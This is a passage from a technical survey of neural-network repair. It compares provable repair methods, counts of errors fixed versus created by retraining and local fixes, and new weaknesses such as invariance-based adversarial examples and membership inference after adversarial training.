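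Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by making two copies of the network. The first copy determines which units are on. The second calculates the output, but its units follow the first copy's on/off pattern instead of their own sums. The two copies start with the same weights, so together they give the same answers as the original network. The repair then changes one layer of the second copy only. Because the boundaries can't move, the output for any given input is

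new output = old output + J · Δ,

where Δ is the list of weight changes and J records how strongly each weight affects each output score for that input. In an ordinary ReLU network, this formula holds only for changes too small to switch a unit. In the decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size.

A demand such as "the score for fox squirrel must exceed every other score" now becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear program, a standard kind of problem with fast solvers. The size of Δ can be either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. Keeping Δ small is meant to limit side effects.

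### A small linear program

Suppose a classifier computes the score 0.3a + 0.5b − 0.5 and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (1, 0) scores −0.2, and the developer wants it to score at least 0.1. The input (0, 0.8) scores −0.1, which is correct, so it must stay negative. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the two weights and Δ₃ is the change to the constant, or bias, the demands are

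−0.2 + Δ₁ + Δ₃ ≥ 0.1

−0.1 + 0.8Δ₂ + Δ₃ < 0,

and the solver minimises |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃|.

Raising the bias by 0.3 meets the first demand but violates the second, because the score of (0, 0.8) rises to 0.2. Raising the first weight by 0.3 meets both, giving scores of 0.1 and −0.1. No smaller total change would work, because the first demand requires Δ₁ and Δ₃ to add up to at least 0.3.

However, this repair also raises the score of the unlisted input (1, 0.2) from −0.1 to 0.2. If its correct label is negative, the repair has created a new error without violating the guarantee. The developer could add a third demand to keep (1, 0.2) negative, but the second weight would have to fall by more than 1. The total change would rise from 0.3 to more than 1.3, which could change the classification of many other inputs.

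### From listed points to whole regions

A developer may want a guarantee for infinitely many inputs, such as every blend of a clear digit and the same digit in fog. If a linear function's outputs are within the required limits at the corners of a region, they are within those limits throughout the region. So if a region lies inside one linear piece of the network, checking its corners is enough.

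Repairing a region's endpoints isn't enough when the region crosses a boundary between the network's linear pieces. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. After the two endpoints are repaired, their outputs are 0.35 and 0.40, but the input 2 gives 0.532.

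Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by splitting the region along the network's boundaries, then listing the corners of every piece. The repair doesn't move the boundaries, so the list remains valid. For 100 lines between clear and foggy digits, the list contained 16,024 points. This method requires functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU, whereas repairing individual points also works with smooth ones. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the dimension of the region, so their experiments covered only lines and two-dimensional slices.

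One experiment used a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The network has five inputs and 13,350 weights, and it violated a known safety rule. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space in 21 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations elsewhere and broke none of 5,466 correct decisions. The repair succeeded only in the last layer, and the solver proved that changing any other single layer could not meet the requirements.

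### Local patches

A decoupled repair can still affect inputs far from the listed errors. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) argue that a small change in the weights is the wrong goal, because changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small network that changes the output almost only in the linear region containing the error.

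A linear program first finds the smallest correction p(x) that makes the whole region satisfy the specification. A second function, g(x), equals 1 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 outside it. The patch combines them:

patch(x) = ReLU( p(x) + K·g(x) − K ) − ReLU( −p(x) + K·g(x) − K )

K is at least as large as the absolute value of p(x) for every x. Suppose p(x) is 0.3 everywhere and K is also 0.3. Inside the region, the patch adds 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. Where g has fallen to 0, both terms are zero and the output is unchanged. Halfway down the slope, where g is 0.5, the patch adds 0.15.

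For ReLU networks, Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists, that it fixes the patched region, and that it changes no other regions except those touching it. These neighbouring regions may change slightly, but those that met the specification still do. The guarantees about other regions hold only if the slope of g is steep enough. The proof shows that such a slope exists, but Fu and Li leave calculating how steep it must be to future work.

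In a test on a simplified aircraft network, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions, and none of the 79 correct regions checked became faulty. In a test on handwritten digits, the errors to repair came from the test set itself, and repairing 100 of them raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those 100 images make up 1% of the 10,000-image test set, so the patches seem to have fixed almost nothing else.

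Tao and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found cases where the guarantee fails. If two listed inputs lie in the same region and no single patch can satisfy the requirements for both, REASSURE's software returns an incorrect network instead of reporting a failure. Requirements for neighbouring regions can also conflict along their shared boundary. Fu and Li state their theorems for one specification at a time, which may explain why these cases fail despite the proof.

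Patches can also be very large. In a digit classifier with 89,610 weights, each patched region added 164,851 more. To repair a network with 60 million weights, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer, which made the patch about a thousand times smaller. The repair is then local only in that layer's feature space, so pictures that look different may share a patch.

### Repairs that keep the network's structure

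Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, produces an ordinary network of the original size. It can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. To keep the problem linear, it fixes whether each unit is on or off for each listed input, usually keeping the state from before the repair. Any solution is then guaranteed to satisfy the specification. But these extra constraints exclude some valid repairs, so the method can fail even when a repair exists.

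To repair a region, APRNN forces all its corners to share one on/off pattern, adjusting several layers in turn if necessary. The network is then linear across the whole region, so checking the corners is enough.

The method can handle regions with many dimensions as long as they have few corners. In one test, the corners were seven rotated versions of a foggy 8, and the guarantee covered every blend of them. But blending two rotated pictures overlays them rather than producing a rotation in between, so the guarantee doesn't cover the intermediate angles. Accuracy on the same five digits, rotated one degree at a time, still rose from 35.8% to 99.3%.

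This method cannot feasibly protect against small changes to every pixel, because the permitted changes to a 784-pixel digit form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. When Tao and colleagues let only 16 pixels vary, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took more than three and a half hours.

### Inputs outside the specification

The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted inputs, so experiments have to show what happens to them. The table gives results from Sotoudeh and Thakur for the decoupled network and from Tao and colleagues for the other methods. The last two columns are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

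| Method | Network | Weights | Inputs with a guarantee | Similar inputs | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled network | SqueezeNet, nine classes | 727,626 | 752 difficult photographs | – | −5.3 |
| Decoupled network | Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy | +42.9 | −2.4 |
| APRNN | Digit classifier | 89,610 | 100 foggy digits | +31.5 | −1.3 |
| APRNN | ResNet152 | 60.2 million | 50 foggy photographs | +19.0 | −1.3 |
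| APRNN | VGG19 | 143.7 million | 50 foggy photographs | +23.0 | −0.02 |
| REASSURE | Digit classifier | 89,610 | 100 foggy digits | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup table | Digit classifier | 89,610 | 100 foggy digits | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table stores the listed images with their correct labels and overrides the network when one of them appears. It guarantees the correct answer for every listed image, has no side effects, and takes less than a second to build. Because a guarantee for listed points is this easy to get, the other methods are worth using only if they also correct similar errors or cover a whole region. By that standard, REASSURE did no better than the lookup table in this test.

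The large networks' gains on similar inputs are less impressive than they look, because those inputs were the same 50 photographs with lighter or heavier fog. The digit experiment was a better test because it used different foggy images. But fine-tuning with one of two settings did better on those images than the decoupled repair, so the guarantee wasn't what made the repair work on them.

The reported loss for SqueezeNet is probably too low. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and used the same test images, only about 500 of them, both to choose the layer with the smallest loss and to measure that loss.

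The type of unit also matters. When Tao and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function common in language models, APRNN still fixed 100 foggy digits, as guaranteed, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 42 points.

### Guarantees against attacks

A repair can protect a box with too many corners to list by using a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output. The verifier gives an upper limit on how bad any input in the box could be, whereas PGD searches for one bad input.

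*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit as a training loss. Its method, PatchPro, starts with original images and versions that an attacker has altered. It surrounds each original with a box containing all the changes the attacker is allowed to make. For each wrong class, the verifier finds a linear formula whose value is never lower than the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score.

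For example, the formula might be 2a − b − 1 for a box in which a runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. Its highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the verifier can't rule out a successful attack. PatchPro then trains a small patch network and adds its output to the original network's. If training lowers the constant from −1 to −1.2, the highest value becomes −0.1, and no attack inside the box can make that wrong class win.

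A positive limit doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the formula may be too conservative. PatchPro can split a box in two to get tighter limits and continue training. If it runs out of attempts, it returns the repaired network without a guarantee. Chi and colleagues report that PatchPro achieved provable repairs in all cases across several image datasets.

These guarantees cover only the boxes around the listed images. For any other input, PatchPro uses a rule of thumb to choose which patches to apply, and the proof does not apply. A new photograph of the same object would almost certainly fall outside every box. An attacker who can choose the starting photograph therefore has no reason to use a protected one.

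In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen give up the guarantee so that they can cover more inputs. They argue that provable repair becomes infeasible beyond a few hundred inputs, because it fails unless it meets every requirement. Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment with 752 photographs partly supports this. Seven of the ten layers had a solution, two had none, and the attempt on one ran out of time.

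Their alternative, DefEnSyn, inserts short programs between the part of a network that extracts features and the part that chooses the class. These programs are meant to overwrite features that attacks disturb, often with more stable features that carry similar information. One program, for example, replaces feature 3 with feature 100 plus 3.267, feature 136 with feature 2 divided by feature 51, and feature 121 with the constant −3.761. DefEnSyn first tries very short programs to learn which features are worth changing, then uses the results to build longer programs. It keeps several programs and picks one at random for each input.

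On ImageNet classifiers with up to 22 million weights, DefEnSyn raised accuracy under attack by 71 percentage points when the attacker could change every pixel slightly. The gain was 44 points against attacks that changed only a few pixels, and 15 against attacks that limited the overall size of the change. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 1 point. The attackers in these tests could query the defended network many times but could not see inside it. An attacker who knew the programs could take them into account, so these results are not evidence of protection against such an attacker.

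### Who writes the specification

A proof is useful only if someone can write a correct specification for it. Nobody can define a malignant lesion as a set of inequalities between pixel values. A specification can also be wrong. If a permitted change to an image alters its correct label, as in some of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, guaranteeing the same label for every permitted change forces the classifier to give a wrong answer.

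Supporters can reply that repairing a list of errors requires only correct labels, which ordinary retraining needs too. Some fields also have explicit rules that apply to every input. For the same aircraft network, Tao and colleagues divided the relevant parts of the input space into 27,600 pieces. In 102 seconds, APRNN produced a network that provably obeys all five of its safety rules everywhere, which no number of random tests could establish.

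A complete specification also prevents the repair from creating new violations of the same rules. When Tao and colleagues earlier repaired only 24 small boxes, 0.6% of about 284 million previously safe test points became unsafe. However, repairing against the complete specification was feasible because the network has only five inputs.

Another general rule is fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as race, get the same decision. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs classifiers to follow such rules by calculating limits on their outputs, much as PatchPro does. In the best case, the repair generalised to 95.93% of a full dataset and 93.16% of the entire input space, so even a rule that is easy to state can be hard to prove for every input.

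The rule must also take a form that the solver can handle. One aircraft rule allows either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program can't express an either-or condition. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore had to use a stricter rule, which requires the piece of advice that the original network scored higher at each point. Their repaired network satisfies the original rule, but the stricter rule may exclude better repairs.

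When nobody can write a rule for the network's inner layers, software can try to infer one. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) looks for on/off patterns that appear when the network classifies inputs correctly. In its small example, one unit is off and its neighbour is on for every input correctly labelled 0, but both are on for a misclassified input. A solver changes one weight from −1.5 to −1.9, which switches the first unit off and corrects the label without changing the labels of the other inputs.

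On digits and CIFAR-10, NNrepair raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on inputs with a backdoor trigger and 10.40 points on adversarial examples. Overall accuracy on ordinary inputs improved by only 0.20 points. NNrepair infers its rules from patterns in a sample of inputs, so the rules may have exceptions. When they do, the network can still give the wrong answer even if the solver satisfies the rule exactly.

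## How many errors each kind of fix corrects and how many it creates

Supporters of targeted repair argue that a small, local change breaks fewer correct decisions than retraining, while supporters of retraining reply that small changes correct too few errors to matter. Most results so far can't settle this because researchers tested their own methods on classifiers they chose themselves. You et al. instead ran sixteen methods on the same five image classifiers.

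### Sixteen methods on the same classifiers

You et al. started with 36 published methods and dropped one older method and 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt. Of the remaining 16, six adjust the whole model, usually by retraining or fine-tuning it on selected or altered images. Eight look for the neurons or individual weights that cause errors and change only those. Two work on layers: REASSURE, which adds a patch network, and 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to search for the smallest sufficient change.

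The sixteen methods in the study did not include adversarial retraining, rank-one editing, or plain retraining on the misclassified images, so its results don't show how these three compare with the methods it tested.

The researchers used these classifiers and divided the images as follows:

| Images | Network (layers) | Accuracy before repair | Training | Validation | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
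| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 (8) | 97.90% | 54,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| UTKFace (faces, two classes) | FaceNet (11) | 90.33% | 17,778 | 1,975 | 1,976 | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 (42) | 86.22% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S (colour and grey images) | ResNet18 (69) | 65.54% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 (249) | 71.70% | 1.2 million | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

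Methods that needed extra images took them from the repair set. The researchers picked the best repaired version of each classifier on the validation set, measured it on the test set, and ran every experiment three times. The average results were:

| Kind of method | Methods | Usable results | Relative change in accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 25 of 30 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
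| Neuron-level | 8 | 32 of 40 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level | 2 | 6 of 10 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |

The repair rates are percentages of the original errors, not of all test inputs. Simple averages of the individual repair rates are 19.5%, 7.2% and 4.9%. You et al. must therefore have weighted the results differently, but the ranking is the same.

Local methods broke fewer correct decisions on average than whole-model methods. Layer-level methods broke about half as many, although this figure is based on only two methods and six results. Neuron-level methods broke nearly as many as whole-model methods and corrected only half as large a share of errors. On average, both kinds of local method broke more decisions than they corrected, so accuracy fell.

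The comparison understates how many errors whole-model methods create. Five of their 30 attempts reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and the study gives no other figures for these failures. No local method did this, though many could not run at all on some of the networks. A classifier that loses 10% of its accuracy must have a negative flip rate of at least 7% to 9% on these datasets. If 1.94% is a simple average over the 25 usable results, including the five failures would raise it to at least 2.9%.

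The number of new errors depended more on the size of the change to the model than on its location. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes the whole model on images made to resemble the failures, had an average negative flip rate of 0.48%. I-REPAIR changes only selected weights, but by large amounts, and its average was 4.05%. The most conservative methods changed the model so little that they created almost no errors and corrected almost none. VERE, which uses a verifier to guide changes to individual neurons, ran only on CIFAR-10, where it corrected about four of the 689 errors and created about three new ones. GenMuNN, which tries random mutations of suspicious weights, corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

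At the other extreme, Editable Training retrains the network so that later corrections will disturb it less. On CIFAR-10S it corrected 36.49% of the errors, or about 12.6% of all test images, but it introduced new errors on 12.39% of all test images. Accuracy therefore hardly changed, even though a quarter of the images switched between right and wrong.

You and colleagues also counted how often a method corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy. They found 11 such cases among the 63 usable results, although their table appears to contain 12. By their count, whole-model methods met this modest standard in ten of 25 results, or ten of 30 including the failures, and local methods met it in one of 38.

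### Larger networks

The results got worse as the networks grew. Apricot trains about 20 extra copies of a network on parts of the data, then moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that get an input right. On the small digit network, it corrected over 70% of the errors and raised accuracy by 1.18%. On CIFAR-10S, it corrected 2.62% of the errors and slightly lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, it was one of the five failures.

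The correction rate of neuron-level search fell even more. Arachne, which uses an evolutionary search to adjust a few suspicious weights, corrected 12.70% of the errors on digits but only 0.34% on ImageNet, or about 24 of more than 7,000. Fine-tuning and retraining on selected or altered images did better on ImageNet, and You and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for large models.

Each dataset had its own network, so the results don't separate the effect of a larger network from that of a harder task. The digit results also involve very few images, since the classifier made only 105 errors on the test set and a repair rate of 70% means about 74 corrected digits. But other research has found a similar pattern. *Repairing DNN Architecture* tested methods that change a network's design rather than its weights, and found that all of them failed on larger and more complicated models. On the smaller,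 simpler models, random search did about as well as the specialised methods and sometimes better.

### Two methods that use explanations

Two of the sixteen methods start from an explanation of the errors. HUDD groups the errors by their heatmaps and retrains the whole network on similar images. *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced INNER, which uses probes to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. It then adjusts the neurons it identifies as responsible, so that the features of misclassified inputs more closely resemble those of correctly classified ones.

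These are the approximate numbers of test images each method corrected and broke, calculated from You and colleagues' averages for three of the datasets:

| Images | Errors before | HUDD corrected | HUDD broke | INNER corrected | INNER broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 105 | 53 | 17 | 23 | 89 |
| UTKFace | 191 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 689 | 251 | 239 | 61 | 68 |

HUDD ranked among the top three in accuracy on four of the five datasets, and it improved accuracy on CIFAR-10S by about 5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 86.22% to 86.47%, a net gain of about 12 images, although almost 500 decisions changed.

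INNER broke more decisions than it corrected on all three datasets in the table. Its negative flip rate was even higher on CIFAR-10S (9.60%) and ImageNet (5.30%). These rates are high for a method that diagnoses the error and selects particular neurons to change.

Chen and colleagues designed INNER partly because earlier repairs had made classifiers less fair or easier to attack, and they report that it preserves accuracy, fairness and robustness. Of these three claims, the independent results best support the one about fairness. You and colleagues measured how differently a classifier treated two groups, such as people of different races, using a score on which 0 means no difference. INNER reduced this score by 33.66% on faces and by 8.23% on CIFAR-10S, where the groups were colour and grey images. HUDD reduced it by 23.76% on faces. But the face classifier's score started at about 0.02,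 so INNER's 33.66% reduction is a change of less than 0.01, measured on a test set of fewer than 2,000 people.

Robustness varied much more. On digits, INNER raised the attack success rate from about 81% to 99.70%. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the rate from about 65% to 58%, but the three runs varied so much that the size of the benefit is uncertain. The rate also fell on ImageNet, rose on CIFAR-10S and hardly changed on faces. The 99.70% rate on digits is higher than the repaired classifier's accuracy of 96.59%, which is impossible under the formula printed by You and colleagues. They must have used a different calculation, so their rates are safer for comparing methods within the study than for comparison with other research.

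They state that HUDD reduced robustness in every case, and suggest that it fitted the repaired network too closely to a few failures. HUDD's attack success rate worsened by 7.36% on digits and 7.79% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it worsened by only 0.04%, which is less than the variation between runs, so their statement is not quite right there.

### Retraining reshuffles the right answers

Researchers had noticed before this comparison that retraining can introduce new errors. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *NEURECOVER* that engineers in safety-critical fields often examine a classifier's failures one by one and judge whether each is acceptable. If new failures appear, the engineers have to repeat that work, even when accuracy has improved.

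Their method, NeuRecover, uses the history of the network's training to decide which weights are safe to change. It compares the final network with the version saved one pass through the data earlier, and sorts the inputs whose answers changed into those that improved and those that got worse. It then selects weights that meet three conditions:

1. The weight changed a lot between the two versions.
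2. It strongly affects inputs that got worse.
3. It does not strongly affect inputs that improved.

A search algorithm tries many combinations of new values for the selected weights. It keeps the combinations that fix the most errors while preserving a sample of correct answers that were close to being wrong.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with Arachne and with retraining from scratch, using three networks on each of three datasets: traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. For retraining, they added misclassified images and some correctly classified ones to the original data. They report a "break rate", which divides the broken decisions by the number that were originally right instead of by all inputs. The table converts their CIFAR-10 results for two networks, averaged over several splits of the data, into approximate counts per 10,000 test images:

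| Network | Errors before | NeuRecover corrected | NeuRecover broke | Retraining corrected | Retraining broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network | 2,542 | 152 | 371 | 970 | 825 |
| VGG16 | 1,912 | 320 | 330 | 692 | 409 |

NeuRecover had a lower break rate than retraining in six of the nine combinations of network and dataset. But retraining corrected more errors and raised accuracy in all nine, while NeuRecover raised accuracy in only two. Part of retraining's advantage may come from the extra data, since the original networks had trained on only four-fifths of the available images.

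It looked better when the developer wanted to correct one specific mistake. Tokui and colleagues chose cats labelled as dogs in CIFAR-10, and shirts labelled as T-shirts in the clothing images. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, there were about 339 of the cat errors:

| Method | Cat errors corrected | Correct decisions broken, all classes | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.33 |
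| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.00 |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.23 |

Retraining still raised accuracy because it also corrected several hundred errors outside the targeted set. Across the six combinations in this test, NeuRecover broke between slightly under a tenth and a quarter as many correct decisions as retraining did. For engineers who have to review each one, 40 new failures are much better than 400. But NeuRecover left about 95% of the targeted errors uncorrected.

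Tokui and colleagues also found that retraining had a "shuffling effect", correcting many decisions and breaking many others, even within one class. In the clothing dataset, for example, the retrained network recognised many coats that the old one had missed, but missed many that the old one had recognised. Finding this damage requires comparing the two networks on each image, because accuracy for each class would not have revealed it.

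In a later independent test by You et al., NeuRecover corrected about 47 of the 689 errors on CIFAR-10 and turned about 68 correct decisions into errors. They couldn't run it on the ImageNet network because they had no earlier versions of that network.

### Which decisions change

In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues used Arachne to repair the three most frequent mistakes in each of three image classifiers, then compared the inputs whose answers changed with those whose answers stayed the same. The errors that Arachne corrected tended to have only a small gap between the probabilities of the classifier's first and second choices. High-confidence errors usually remained. The correct decisions that Arachne broke also tended to be ones where the classifier's answer was ambiguous.

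The worst mistakes are harder to repair. A classifier that gives a malignant tumour a 51% chance of being benign may need only a small change, but one that gives it a 99% chance needs a much larger change, which is likely to affect other inputs too.

A developer can also predict some of the damage from a repair. Ishimoto and colleagues trained simple models to predict which decisions would change, using the original classifier's probabilities and the correct labels. Given one decision that Arachne broke and one that it left intact, these models ranked the broken one as more at risk about 93% of the time. Given one error that Arachne corrected and one that it did not, they ranked the corrected one as more likely to be fixed 77% of the time. These scores may be somewhat high because the researchers repaired each classifier three times and pooled the results, so the same image could appear in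 both the training and the test data for the prediction models.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains flips after retraining similarly. When the correct class leads its nearest rival by only a small margin, a slight shift in the boundary between them can change the answer. The paper finds flips most likely when a developer adds new classes. HUDD's gaze classifier needed a new class for eyes looking at the centre, so correcting such an error could put many existing decisions at risk. The paper's method adds a term to the training loss that preserves the margins of the old classes.

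### Flips in adversarially trained classifiers

Few studies count how many of an ordinary classifier's correct decisions become wrong after adversarial retraining. Published accuracies give only a minimum, because the negative flip rate can't be smaller than the loss of accuracy. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, so replacing the ordinary network with it would produce a negative flip rate of at least 0.4%. The rate would probably be higher, because the new network would also correct some of the old one's errors, and these corrections would offset additional new errors in the accuracy figures.

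Angioni and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence. They measured what happens when one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier replaces another, using seven from the RobustBench leaderboard. In one replacement, the error rate on ordinary images fell only from 12.97% to 12.89%, but 4.09% of the images went from right to wrong, so about 4.17% must have gone from wrong to right. The classifiers differed in design and training method, so these figures show the effect of switching to a different robust model, not of retraining the same one.

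Robustness negative flips affected roughly 2% to 6% of images in updates to a more robust classifier. Angioni and colleagues then tried to reduce both kinds of flip by fine-tuning the new classifier in three ways. Positive-congruent training (PCT) keeps its scores on ordinary images close to the old classifier's. PCAT does the same with adversarial examples. Their own method, RCAT, also uses adversarial examples and minimises

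γ × classification loss + α × distance from the new classifier's original scores + β × distance from the old classifier's scores.

The three constants add up to 1. The last term applies only where the old classifier gave the right answer, so RCAT copies the old classifier only in those cases and is designed to preserve what the new classifier has gained.

The table gives averages over ten updates in which the new classifier was both more accurate and more robust. The researchers picked the ten with the most new failures under attack, so the flip rates are higher than for a typical update. All figures are percentages of test images:

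| Update | Wrong on ordinary images | Negative flips | Wrong under attack | New failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| PCT | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| PCAT | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| RCAT | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

PCT removed much of the protection that adversarial training had provided, although it looks best when only ordinary errors and flips are counted. In one update it cut the error rate on ordinary images from 12.89% to 5.35% but raised the error rate under attack from 40.65% to 84.05%. RCAT removed about a third of the ordinary flips with almost no loss of robustness, but it barely reduced the new failures under attack and slightly increased them in three of the ten updates.

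### Combining the old and new classifiers

A developer can also keep the old classifier and use both, without changing how the new one learns. You et al. tested five ways of doing this. Soft voting averages the two classifiers' probabilities. Hard voting takes the most common label, but two classifiers that disagree always tie, so in practice it uses the more confident one's label. The other three methods estimate which classifier is more trustworthy on a given input. One adds noise to the input to see how stable each answer is, another randomly switches off units, and the third uses labelled images to put the two classifiers' confidence on the same scale.

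Suppose a tumour is malignant, and the old classifier gives "malignant" a probability of 0.8 but the repaired one gives it only 0.4. Soft voting averages these to 0.6, so the tumour is still labelled malignant. But averaging can also undo a repair. If the old classifier gives "malignant" 0.3 and the repaired one gives it 0.6, the average is 0.45 and the tumour is again labelled benign. Voting helps most when the repaired classifier is less confident about its new errors than about its corrections.

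You et al. tried the five methods on one repaired classifier from each dataset and report similar trends. They give details for the face classifier repaired with Apricot, where combining the models reduced negative flips, attack success and unfairness while keeping accuracy relatively high. They do not discuss how many of the repair's corrections remained. If accuracy stays the same while negative flips fall, the combined system must have lost one correction for every flip it prevented. That may still be a good trade for a doctor who knows the old model's mistakes, but it is a poor one for a developer who set out to remove them. Combining the models also requires running both classifiers on every input.

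## New weaknesses after adversarial retraining

Flip rates cover only the inputs and attacks tested, and critics of adversarial retraining argue that it creates weaknesses these tests miss. A robust classifier may ignore changes that matter, reveal more about its training data, rely more on misleading backgrounds, or help people attack other classifiers. Much of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, when robust classifiers were smaller and were trained on far fewer images, and researchers have since retested only some of it.

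### Ignoring changes that matter

If a change permitted in adversarial retraining turns a 3 into a 5, the classifier learns to keep labeling the image a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such images, called invariance-based adversarial examples, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The change alters the correct label but not the classifier's answer, whereas in an ordinary adversarial example it alters only the classifier's answer.

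Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem comes from how developers measure the size of a change. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.35, while moving the 3 slightly to one side has size 0.5. If a developer trains the classifier against changes of up to 0.3, it may still misread the shifted 3, but training against changes of up to 0.5 forces it to label the 5 as a 3. No limit avoids both errors, because the harmless change is larger than the one that alters the digit. They prove that finding a measure without this problem is as hard as the classification task, since anyone who had one could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

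To create invariance-based examples, the researchers started with a handwritten digit and searched the training data for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then made the original resemble that image as closely as the limit on pixel changes allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed in with unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated method succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

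The researchers then showed several classifiers the images that had changed people's answers. The table gives the share on which each classifier agreed with people:

| Permitted change | Ordinary network | PGD training, 0.3 per pixel | PGD training, limited overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

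Both adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one in every row. Only the 0% result involves changes of the kind and size the network was trained to ignore, and it comes from a small number of images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with different limits on the size of the changes, and found that the networks agreed with people less often as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

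The problem also affected a defence with a proof that it was at least 87% accurate on test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but accuracy in the proof meant keeping the original label, even if the change had turned the image into a different digit. On 100 automated examples within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

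The problem isn't confined to these limits, which supporters can call extreme. It also occurs at the usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255 or about 0.03, although few changes of that size alter what a photograph shows. The 727 attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid in 2024 make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, retested the effect on digits and tried to train against both kinds of example. They generated 500 invariance-based examples for training and asked ten people to label them. For testing they used the handmade examples from the 2020 study. The results are accuracies in per cent:

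| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| PGD examples | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| PGD examples, then invariance-based | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

PGD training again made the network less accurate on invariance-based examples. Training on both kinds at once recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on PGD examples by about ten percentage points. Training on one kind after the other worked less well, because the network lost much of the protection it had gained from the first. Each attack test used only 100 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

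The method also depends on human labels. When Rauter and colleagues used the attack algorithm's labels instead, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. People can label 500 digits in an afternoon, but PGD training generates new examples for every batch of images, and nobody could check invariance-based examples at that rate.

### Revealing who was in the training data

A classifier is often more confident about examples it has trained on, so an attacker can use its confidence to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the classifier on its patients' records, the attacker could learn that the person was a patient there. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how well these membership inference attacks work on robust classifiers.

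The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the classifier's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. With equal numbers of training and test images, its accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2 × (share of training images above the threshold − share of test images above it).

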